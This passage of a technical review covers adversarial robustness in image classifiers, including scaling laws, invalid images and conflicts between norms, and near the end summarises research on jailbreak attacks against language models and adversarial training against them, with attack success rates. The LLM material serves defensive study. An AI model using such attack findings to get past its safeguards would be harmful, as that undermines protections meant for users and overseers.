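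Making a model larger may not be enough to make it robust either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues showing that one simple type of network remains sensitive to perturbations however many parameters it has. On CIFAR-10, size does not seem to be the present obstacle. Prach and Lampert trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 that fitted the training images robustly. One had almost perfect certified accuracy on those images at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, about seven times the 36/255 in their other experiments, but did much worse on test images. Larger models may still become necessary as training sets grow.

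### Computation

Even with enough data and a large enough model, finding a robust classifier might take an infeasible amount of computation. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in $d$ dimensions for which a robust classifier exists and about $d$ examples contain enough information to identify it. They proved that a broad class of algorithms would need a number of steps exponential in a power of $d$ to find it.

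Simple statistics don't reveal the difference between the classes in this construction. For example, one distribution takes the values 1 and −1 with equal probability. Another takes the value 0 with probability 2/3, and $\sqrt{3}$ and $-\sqrt{3}$ with probability 1/6 each. Both have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and an average cube of 0, like a standard normal distribution, but every value of one is at least 0.73 away from every value of the other. Similar pairs with more values can also match the normal distribution's averages of higher powers, up to any chosen power, although the values of the two distributions get closer together.

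Bubeck and colleagues build the full task by choosing a few hidden directions in a high-dimensional space. Along those directions, one class follows the first distribution of such a pair and the other follows the second, both slightly blurred. In every other direction, both classes are normally distributed. Someone who knows the hidden directions can classify the inputs robustly, but anyone else has to search among exponentially many possibilities, and testing one reveals almost nothing about the others.

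One more feature makes ordinary classification easy. It is 0 for one class and a small positive number for the other, so a linear classifier can quickly learn to use it. An attacker can erase this feature, leaving only the hidden directions. Here again a fragile feature reveals the label, but the robust alternative is hard to find because the search requires too much computation, not because there are too few examples.

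The proof covers statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages. These include common methods such as logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent. Other algorithms might succeed, although Bubeck and colleagues think it unlikely. The robust classifier in this task also tolerates only perturbations that are small compared with the inputs.

In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) removed both limitations by using a different task. One class consists of random bit strings, and the other consists of strings from a generator whose output looks random to anyone who does not know two secret primes. With the primes, a classifier can tell the classes apart efficiently, and a robust classifier exists even for perturbations comparable in size to the inputs. Without the primes, no efficient algorithm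 can learn to classify the strings better than chance, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard. Adding a small feature that reveals the label makes ordinary classification easy.

These tasks are highly artificial. The second is essentially code-breaking, and people could not do it by looking at the strings. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question is whether such hardness also occurs for natural distributions. That question is difficult because nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images is.

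On the artificial tasks, where robust evidence is hidden from efficient algorithms, efficient learning leaves robust accuracy close to chance. It is doubtful that the robust evidence in photographs is hidden in a similar way. Adversarially trained networks have exceeded 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, so efficient algorithms can clearly find much of this evidence. Some of the rest might still be computationally hard to extract, but no proof or experiment has identified any such part.

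## How far adversarial training has got on image benchmarks

Adversarial training has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 46% in 2017 to about 75% in 2024, at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. As of July 2026, the public ranking RobustBench had no newer models. Scores might stop rising because the method or the benchmark has reached a limit, or because fewer people are trying to improve them. The causes of the earlier gains help distinguish these explanations.

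### From 46% to 75% on CIFAR-10

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy against twenty steps of PGD. TRADES improved on this, and by 2019 Carmon and colleagues had raised the best result to 62.5% by adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs. Later scores come from AutoAttack, a stricter test, so comparing them with the 62.5% slightly understates the progress since 2019.

The next gains came from artificial images. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues added images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists their best network at 66.10%. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% in 2023 with a better diffusion model. Both teams used a 70-layer WideResNet, so most of the improvement probably came from the images. Peng and colleagues then changed the network's design and reached 71.07%, a gain of only 0.4 points.

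Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the record to 73.71%. Their network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, about 300 million of them distinct. They found that earlier networks had been too large for the amount of data. A network less than a third the size of Wang and colleagues', trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%.

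*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. The paper's larger network scored 72.17% after 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images each, and 74.97% after 10,000 epochs.

The highest score on the ranking is 75.28%, from MeanSparse, a 2024 method by Amini and colleagues that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features after training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that this was still the record in July 2026. MeanSparse leads Wu and colleagues' transformer by only 31 of the 10,000 test images.

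### Robust overfitting

When adversarial training on a small dataset runs for a long time, robust accuracy on test images can peak partway through and then fall, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this effect, now known as robust overfitting, in 2020. The network has to give the same answer everywhere in a region around each training image. It can do that by memorising a separate region for each of 50,000 images, which helps little with new images. In Yang and colleagues' network, accuracy was about 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images.

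The simplest remedy is to stop training early. According to Wu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues held back 1,024 training images, attacked them with PGD after every epoch and kept the version of the network that did best. This avoids the decline but does not help the network learn anything from further training. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident, also helps.

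Artificial images do help with that. If there are enough of them, the network rarely sees the same picture twice, so memorising pictures no longer lowers the training loss much. Wu and colleagues trained their smaller transformer on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and 50 million generated ones:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (40 steps of PGD) |
|---|---|---|
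| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The 17-point gain is probably larger than it would be for a WideResNet, because transformers tend to do badly on small datasets. But Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a WideResNet on generated images alone, and it reached 71.7% under AutoAttack, more than the best earlier network trained on a mixture of real and generated images.

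Training on generated images helps even though the generators learned from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images and so add no new photographs. The design of the generators adds an assumption about how images vary. This fits the suggestion by Bubeck and colleagues that a learner could need fewer examples if it assumed that a neural network could generate the images. At least part of the apparent shortage of data was therefore a failure to learn enough from the existing data.

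### ImageNet and other benchmarks

Bunzel gives the clean and robust accuracy of the most robust model in each of four rankings. All four use MeanSparse. Subtracting one accuracy from the other separates the errors that a model makes anyway from those that need an attacker:

| Benchmark and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Errors without an attack | Extra errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
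| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 6.4% | 18.3% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 24.9% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 21.2% | 16.7% |

CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and its usual perturbation budget is half as large as for the CIFAR datasets. The best ImageNet model would make more than half of its errors even without an attacker, so better ordinary classification could raise its robust accuracy a good deal.

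Progress on ImageNet has been faster recently than on CIFAR-10. The best network in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) scored 47.60%, about 14.5 points below the present record. Artificial images contributed little to the improvement, since Bunzel counts 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models as using no extra training data. Network design and training procedure mattered more. For example, the 47.60% network scored only 43.78% when trained with a one-step attack instead of a two-step one. Two of the stronger recent networks, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, trained for 300 epochs with heavier random alterations to the images, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

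Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. The gap between the most robust model and the best ordinary model is 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 points on ImageNet, but these models differ in design and training data. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

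### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to estimate how far bigger networks and more images could improve adversarial training. They used a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts the loss of larger ones. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, in more than 230 combinations. The images came from seven versions of three generators, and in nearly all cases a network was trained on each image only once.

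These runs are expensive because the attack is part of the training. One ordinary training step costs about as much as three forward passes, where a forward pass means computing the network's output once. One adversarial step costs 27:

- 20 for ten steps of PGD, each with a forward pass and a gradient;
- 1 for the output on the unaltered image;
- 2 for the outputs that the TRADES loss compares;
- 4 for the gradient that updates the weights.

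The quality of the images enters the formula through the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. Lower is better, and zero would mean no measurable difference. The seven versions ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. With $N$ for the number of parameters, $D$ for the number of images and $F$ for the FID, the predicted loss is

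$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{\eta}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that better images can lower but a larger network or dataset cannot. With perfect images, $F$ is zero and the formula reduces to $A/N^\alpha + B/D^\beta + E$. The fitted value of the floor $E$ is 0.48, and the exponents are 0.24 for the network's size ($\alpha$) and 0.23 for the number of images ($\beta$). The constants $A$ and $B$ are 6.69 and 9.89, and the two exponents for image quality are −0.28 ($\zeta$) and 0.16 ($\eta$).

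For the record network, with 366 million parameters, 500 million images and an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. The total is 0.70, and the floor makes up most of it. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their runs:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

This gives 73.6%. The line predicts accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, which tends to be about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack, so the prediction is about a point too low. That is a good prediction for a network larger than any used to fit the line.

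The same formula gives the accuracy to expect from larger computing budgets, if each budget is split between parameters and images in the best way:

| Training operations | With the best existing generator | With perfect generated images |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| $10^{25}$ | 80.2% | 85.7% |
| $10^{30}$ | 82.8% | 88.7% |
| Unlimited | 83.7% | 89.8% |

The bottom right figure is the predicted plateau near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024, or some 700 million times the compute used to train the record network. The best use of that much compute, according to the fitted formula, would be a network with about 3 trillion parameters and a dataset of about 45 trillion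 images.

### How firm the 90% limit is

For the largest network and dataset in the fit, the formula gives an accuracy of about 71%, so the remaining 19 points of the predicted 90% are extrapolation. Six of those points depend on perfect generated images, which no run used.

The levelling-off is also partly built into the formula, which includes a floor on the loss. The fit could have set that floor to zero and did not, which is some evidence that one exists. But Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler law with no floor to runs with one of the best generators. At $10^{25}$ operations, it predicts a loss of 0.50, while the formula with a floor predicts 0.61. On their conversion line, these losses correspond to 88% and 80%. The loss of 0.50 is even below the other formula's floor for those images, which is 0.56. A third formula, which models data quality in a more complicated way, has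 a floor of 0.52 for perfect images, which would put the limit at about 87%.

The conversion from loss to accuracy adds more uncertainty. If the straight line continued, accuracy would reach 100% at a loss of 0.34 and 126% at a loss of zero, so the line has to bend somewhere. The runs cannot show whether it is still straight at a loss of 0.48.

Even if the limit is right, it applies only to one family of networks trained in one way. Wu and colleagues' transformer beat the record WideResNet using 50 million generated images instead of 300 million. MeanSparse reached a higher score with the same WideResNet design by changing the network after training. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that real progress will need more efficient training algorithms and better architectures, not just larger scale.

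The training objective could be part of the problem. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) examines whether a classifier that nearly minimises the training loss also nearly minimises the error rate. For the worst case of a convex loss, the usual objective in adversarial training, there is in general no useful guarantee. For example, if an input is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time. If a second classifier's score is 0.01 at some points near the input and −0.01 at others, an attacker can always pick the wrong sign, so the error is 100%. Yet its logistic loss under attack is only about 0.698, when the lowest possible value is 0.693, so the training loss barely differs between the two classifiers.

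This example needs an ambiguous input, and some losses have guarantees when the labels are less noisy, so it doesn't show that the objective limits CIFAR-10 scores. Zhong also developed a smooth alternative loss that gave higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES in every setting tested, so at least some of the shortfall under the standard recipe is avoidable.

Other studies of scale point in a similar direction but add little precision. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023) is a smaller study, and according to Bartoldson and colleagues, its predictions do not account for the quality of the generated images. The results above suggest that this is an important omission.

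Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2 percentage points, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4 percentage points. Over the full 18,000-fold increase in data, the fitted success rate fell from 36% to 23%. Models with more data also tended to be larger, so this modest drop is partly due to model size.

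These attacks covered parts of an image with geometric masks, pasted in objects or changed the picture's style. The attacker knew nothing about the model and could change the image by any amount. The success rates can't be compared with AutoAttack scores, and they give little information about where adversarial training levels off.

### Images that people also get wrong

The benchmark itself might keep the loss from falling below a certain level. An attack within the budget could change a photograph so much that it no longer shows its labelled class, which would make the label wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues call such images invalid and tested how common they are.

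The research team's record network got 2,629 test images wrong under AutoAttack, including about 630 that it got wrong even without an attack. Three team members and GPT-4 sorted the attacked versions of these images into the ten classes and marked their confidence as high or low. The three people then did the same for the unaltered versions.

On average, the people got about 64% of the attacked images right, compared with 44% for GPT-4. The people's average accuracy was about 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, and each person's was at least 21% lower. Assuming they would get the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

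An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. Some were too unclear to recognise. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had created a convincing picture of another class, so most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. One photograph of a horse, for example, looked like a dog after the attack. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

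Bartoldson and colleagues point out that human accuracy of 90.46% is close to the limit their scaling law predicts. They take this as support for the idea that invalid images cause this limit, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The human figure does not measure how robust people are, because the attack targeted the network. An attack aimed at people might have fooled them more often. Nobody checked the 7,371 images that people supposedly got right. Some of the photographs were also hard to begin with. People misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, which accounts for three or four of the 9.5 percentage points of human error.

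The human accuracy figure also depends on the network attacked. Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that perturbations fool people more easily when they come from an attack on a more robust network. Attacking a better network than this one might therefore produce images that people classify less accurately. People's accuracy on images designed to fool a 74% network need not equal the limit for a much larger one.

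Finally, the count of 727 depends on the rule for validity and on a very small sample of three people from the research team. Under the same rule, a larger group would find fewer invalid images, because each additional person might confidently give the correct answer. The researchers acknowledge the small sample and have put some of the images online as a quiz.

The study is more convincing as evidence that small changes do not always preserve the label. The estimate that overlap between classes explains only a few points of the shortfall on CIFAR-10 was based on the assumption that they do. If the count of 727 invalid images is about right, an attacker can make roughly 7% of the test images invalid at 8/255. But the network also failed on 1,902 images that at least some people could still recognise. Invalid images therefore account for at most 28% of its errors under attack, and the rest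 are failures of the network.

Invalid images do not prove that every classifier must make errors, either. If an attacker alters a photograph of a horse to look like a dog, the resulting picture forces an error only if the attacker could also have made it from a real photograph of a dog. Otherwise, a classifier could label it a horse and be scored as correct, even though people would disagree. The 90% is therefore a rough estimate for classifiers that categorize images as people do. Robust networks need not do so. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* compared robust ImageNet classifiers with human judgements and concluded that robustness does not guarantee similar categories.

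Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the ten-step attack in their training procedure can produce them too. One such image was labeled "horse" but looked like something between a horse and a dog. A network trained on such images learns from bad labels, so removing them might help. The fitted scaling law does not account for this kind of improvement in the method.

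### Robustness without adversarial training

In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, reported a score above the RobustBench record for a network trained without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reported a robust accuracy of 76.63%, averaged over five trained networks, with a clean accuracy of 86.81%. On CIFAR-100, they reported a robust accuracy of 50.44%, more than 5 points above the best in the ranking. Training took about 1/358 as many operations as training the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

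The units in this network behave like coupled oscillators. Each one is a point on a circle that rotates in response to the image, while neighbouring units pull it towards agreement. If a perturbation disturbs a few units, the others are meant to pull them back. Before learning any labels, the network also learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. Without this pretraining, its robust accuracy was 64.98%. An ordinary network scored below 1% with or without the pretraining.

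The tests leave a lot of doubt about the 76.63%. The oscillators start in random positions, so Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages the gradient over 20 random starts. This version contains only two of the usual kinds of attack, both based on gradients. A much cruder attack, in which they computed perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 and applied them to their network, lowered accuracy to 70.59%.

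An attacker who knows everything about a network should do at least as well as one who has never seen it. Here the informed attack did 6 points worse than borrowed perturbations, which suggests that the network's gradients were misleading. The network's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, below the 75.28% of the best adversarially trained model. It is probably lower still, because an attack designed for this network could combine both approaches, and Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the figure. They note that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeded less often than the gradient attacks, as one would expect if the gradients were informative, but the result on borrowed perturbations is stronger evidence that they were misleading.

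The robustness also varies widely with the model's settings, and Habibi and colleagues have no theory that predicts which settings will work. When the units moved on a sphere in four dimensions instead of a circle, clean accuracy rose to about 92% but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Even two runs with the same listed settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%. A version without random starts scored 76.81% under the same two attacks. Because its output is fixed for a given input, anyone could test it with the full AutoAttack and with attacks designed for it.

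## Perturbations outside the set used in training

The CIFAR-10 scores in the ranking measure robustness only to perturbations within one size limit under one norm. Adversarial training is similarly restricted, because its inner search returns only perturbations from a chosen set and the training loss does not penalize errors on any others. An attacker might rotate the photograph, or make large changes to a few pixels rather than small changes to all of them.

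Training on more kinds of perturbation helps, but increasing robustness to one kind can reduce robustness to another.

### Conflicts between norms

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that robustness in one norm can rule out robustness in another. It reuses the task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and 10,000 weak features that are each only slightly correlated with it.

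As before, an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.06 can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. An attacker with an $\ell_1$ budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but would need a budget of 600 to reverse all the weak ones. The accuracy of a classifier under each attack depends on which features it uses:

| Classifier | Accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ 0.06 | Accuracy at $\ell_1$ 2 |
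|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 95% | 0% |
| Averages the weak features | 0.13% | 99.86% |
| Always gives the same answer | 50% | 50% |

No classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can reverse the weak features of an input from class +1, and the $\ell_1$ attacker can reverse the strong feature of an input from class −1. Both results then have a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1, and they follow the same distribution. Any label that is right for one is wrong for the other, so the accuracies under these two attacks add up to 100%. Better attacks can only lower the total.

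Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for $\ell_\infty$ noise and small rotations or shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. They caution that their task is much simpler than real data, and the conflict they measured on CIFAR-10 was far milder. They used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, half the usual one, and an $\ell_1$ budget of about 7.8, enough to change seven colour values from one extreme to the other:

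| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack | Accuracy under $\ell_1$ attack | Accuracy if the attacker picks the worse for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Worse of the two for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Without any conflict, one network could have scored up to 66.2% in the last column, so the shortfall was about 5 points. Part of that shortfall is probably due to poor generalisation, because the jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images.

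An attacker can also combine perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh trained another CIFAR-10 network against both $\ell_\infty$ noise and rotations with shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind for each image, but 56.0% when the attacker could mix them, for example by using half the allowed amount of each.

### A test with 180 attacks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 robust CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of perturbation at 20 strengths each. Three were bounded by norms, and the others included colour changes, small movements of pixels, elastic distortions and changes to JPEG compression.

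Because some of these attacks are much harder to resist than others, Dai and colleagues divided each model's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of a small network trained against that attack, then multiplied by 100. The best model averaged 67.76 over all the attacks. When they scored each model by its worst attack instead, the best result was 3.30. Since no specialist network can be more than 100% accurate, even the leading model got at most 3.3% of images right under some attack, compared with 10% for random guessing.

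The methods that raised scores on the single-norm benchmark were less reliable here. In separate experiments, Dai and colleagues trained networks against perturbations limited by a measure of perceptual similarity:

- Smaller networks generally resisted the full range of attacks better than larger ones.
- A million generated images raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same.
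- Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because the networks became more vulnerable to elastic distortions.

The 16 models are older than the current RobustBench leaders, which might do better. However, *Auto-ART* reports that leading models still have a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness across several kinds of perturbation.

### A threshold that fails on grey backgrounds

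Tramèr and Boneh inspected the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues and found how its protection fails outside its threat model. The network's first layer contains filters that respond only to pixel values above 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are either 0 (black) or 1 (white). An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 can't push a black pixel past the first threshold, so these filters block most of the perturbation.

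An $\ell_2$ attacker can push a few pixels well past 0.3. PGD has difficulty finding such perturbations because the gradient through these filters is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network of the same design that kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2, but an attack that used no gradients reduced this to 14.0%. The good $\ell_2$ robustness that Mądry and colleagues had measured with PGD was therefore probably an artefact of the attack.

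The thresholds may also partly explain why attacks succeed more often on test images that differ more from the training data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, used a network's internal features to measure each test image's distance from its five nearest training images. On CIFAR-10, attacks on an adversarially trained network succeeded more often on images that were further away. The paper calls an image a blind spot if it is valid and correctly classified but too far from the training data for adversarial training to protect it. Unusual images may also be harder to classify, so the correlation doesn't prove that distance is the cause, but it fits the other evidence that robust training lacks enough data.

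They then created blind spots in MNIST by lowering the contrast of the digits, which turns the black background dark grey. They reduced the attacker's budget in proportion. The network of Mądry and colleagues still classified about 98% of the unattacked digits correctly, but attacks became far more successful:

| Contrast | Background value | Attacker's budget | Highest value the attacker can give the background | Attack success rate |
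|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.5% |
| 70%, with a lighter background | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

By Zhang and colleagues' own measure, the change hardly affected the images' distance from the training data, though they argue that it moves images away from that data. The threshold at 0.3 is a simpler explanation for the lost robustness, because on the original digits the attacker can only just reach it, and every step in the table takes the background further past it. If the threshold is the cause, these results are weak evidence for a general law about distance, but they still show that a change few people would notice can remove nearly all of a network's robustness without affecting its ordinary accuracy.

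### Ignoring changes that matter

Training with a much larger budget, so that the network ignores every change an attacker is likely to make, means training it to ignore some changes that alter what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish excessive invariance, where the network's answer stays the same when the true class changes, from excessive sensitivity, where the answer changes although the true class does not.

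Any single perturbation budget leaves a network open to one of two errors, because norms are a poor measure of what people see. For example, replacing the bird in an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 19, but random noise of the same size leaves the bird easy to recognise. A network that ignores all perturbations of that size will miss the pineapple, and one trained with a smaller budget may be fooled by the noise.

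Finding a better measure of distance is no easier than solving the original classification task. If any two images of the same class were always closer than any two of different classes, a classifier could correctly classify any new image by comparing it with one example of each class and picking the nearest.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for the training image of another class that best matched it after small rotations and shifts, then used that image to alter the digit within an $\ell_\infty$ budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels were the same new digit.

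At a budget of 0.3, 21% of the automatic alterations and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. By comparison, people all gave the same label for 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

Robust networks did worse than an ordinary one on the digits whose label had changed. At a budget of 0.3, the ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of these digits, while the network of Mądry and colleagues agreed with them on none. The sample is small, but when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks, those trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often.

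One network was proved to have at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under any perturbation of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but accuracy in it means matching the original label, even when people see a different digit.

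These budgets are very large, and MNIST is unusually simple. The invalid images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark suggest that the problem already affects a small share of images at 8/255. It would get worse at larger budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, yet some defences aim for robustness at 32/255.

### Language models

A small change is even harder to define for text, because replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting the whole sentence can preserve it. Developers also want a chatbot to avoid giving harmful answers to any request, not just to slightly altered versions of known ones.

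Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that progress is much harder for language models than it was for image classifiers. Adversarial training needs a good search for the worst input, but gradients guide that search poorly because text consists of separate symbols. People still find worse inputs than automated searches do. Attackers can still get harmful answers from safety-trained language models, including adversarially trained ones.

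Measuring success is harder too. A program can check whether an image classifier chose the right label, but deciding whether a free-form answer is harmful takes judgement. Researchers often leave this to another language model, which can make mistakes or be fooled. A model can also score perfectly by refusing every request, so a test has to measure how useful the model remains. Companies may update their models without saying so, which makes results difficult to reproduce.

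Rando and colleagues also describe an opposing view, that preventing harmful answers might be simpler than classifying images robustly. On this view, the model only has to avoid one kind of behaviour, whatever the context, while an image classifier must still be able to give every answer. For scientific work, they recommend studying narrower, precisely defined problems.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) mostly studied language models turned into classifiers, such as spam filters, and let an attacker add a short string to the end of each text. The adversarially trained models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. In each round of training, the researchers attacked the current model to create 200 new examples and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered texts.

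On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation than smaller ones to become equally robust.

The protection from adversarial training again depended on the threat model. When the attacker inserted the adversarial string shortly before the end of the text, larger spam filters kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When the string came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted the attack.

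Howe and colleagues also compared the computation needed for attack and defence. At any given model size, the attacker gained if both sides doubled their computation. This advantage was smaller for larger models, and if that trend continued well beyond the sizes tested, defenders might eventually have the advantage.

For chatbots, the length of the added text can serve as a rough substitute for a perturbation budget. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied how well training on short additions protects against longer ones. For a simplified linear model, they proved an upper bound on the error under attack that grows with $\sqrt{a}/t$, where $a$ is the length of the attacker's addition and $t$ is the length used in training. Making the attack six times as long increases this term about 2.4 times. In experiments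 on five open models, training with additions of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) reduced the success rate of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30%. This helps because generating long additions during training takes a lot of computation. The finding applies to longer versions of the same attack, not to other ways of phrasing a request.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) address that problem in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They attribute it to training requests that cover too little of natural language, an explanation similar to the one for blind spots. They used a second language model to generate varied requests for each kind of harmful answer, then trained against perturbations of the numbers that represent those requests inside the model.

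The test used five attacks on 100 kinds of harmful request, and a request counted as a failure if any attack succeeded. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the failure rate was 36%, compared with 77% for the best earlier method. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it was 18% instead of 75%. In a separate experiment on the Llama model, increasing variety by generating 16 requests instead of 1 for each kind of harmful answer lowered the success rate of the strongest attack from 54% to 22%.

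That attack generated its requests the same way the training method did, so the test may favour the new defence. The training also lowered the Qwen model's score from 0.748 to 0.464 on a test of whether models still help with harmless requests.

Rando and colleagues describe robustness to norm-bounded perturbations as necessary but not sufficient. Raising a model's robust accuracy, or the maximum it can reach, does not by itself make the model secure against attacks outside its threat model.

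## Defences that add noise to the input or clean it

Adversarial training protects a network mainly against the perturbations its developers chose to train on. Some defences avoid that choice by changing each input before the network classifies it. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the class the network predicts most often. Purification tries to remove the perturbation, usually with a generative model. Smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee, but only against small perturbations. Purification at first seemed to beat adversarial training, but most of its advantage disappeared under stronger attacks.

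### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection a vote gives. They start with any classifier, which they call the base classifier, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the image. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the base classifier gives most often. If it gives that class for a share $p$ of the noisy copies, and $p$ is more than half, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

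$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. As before, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

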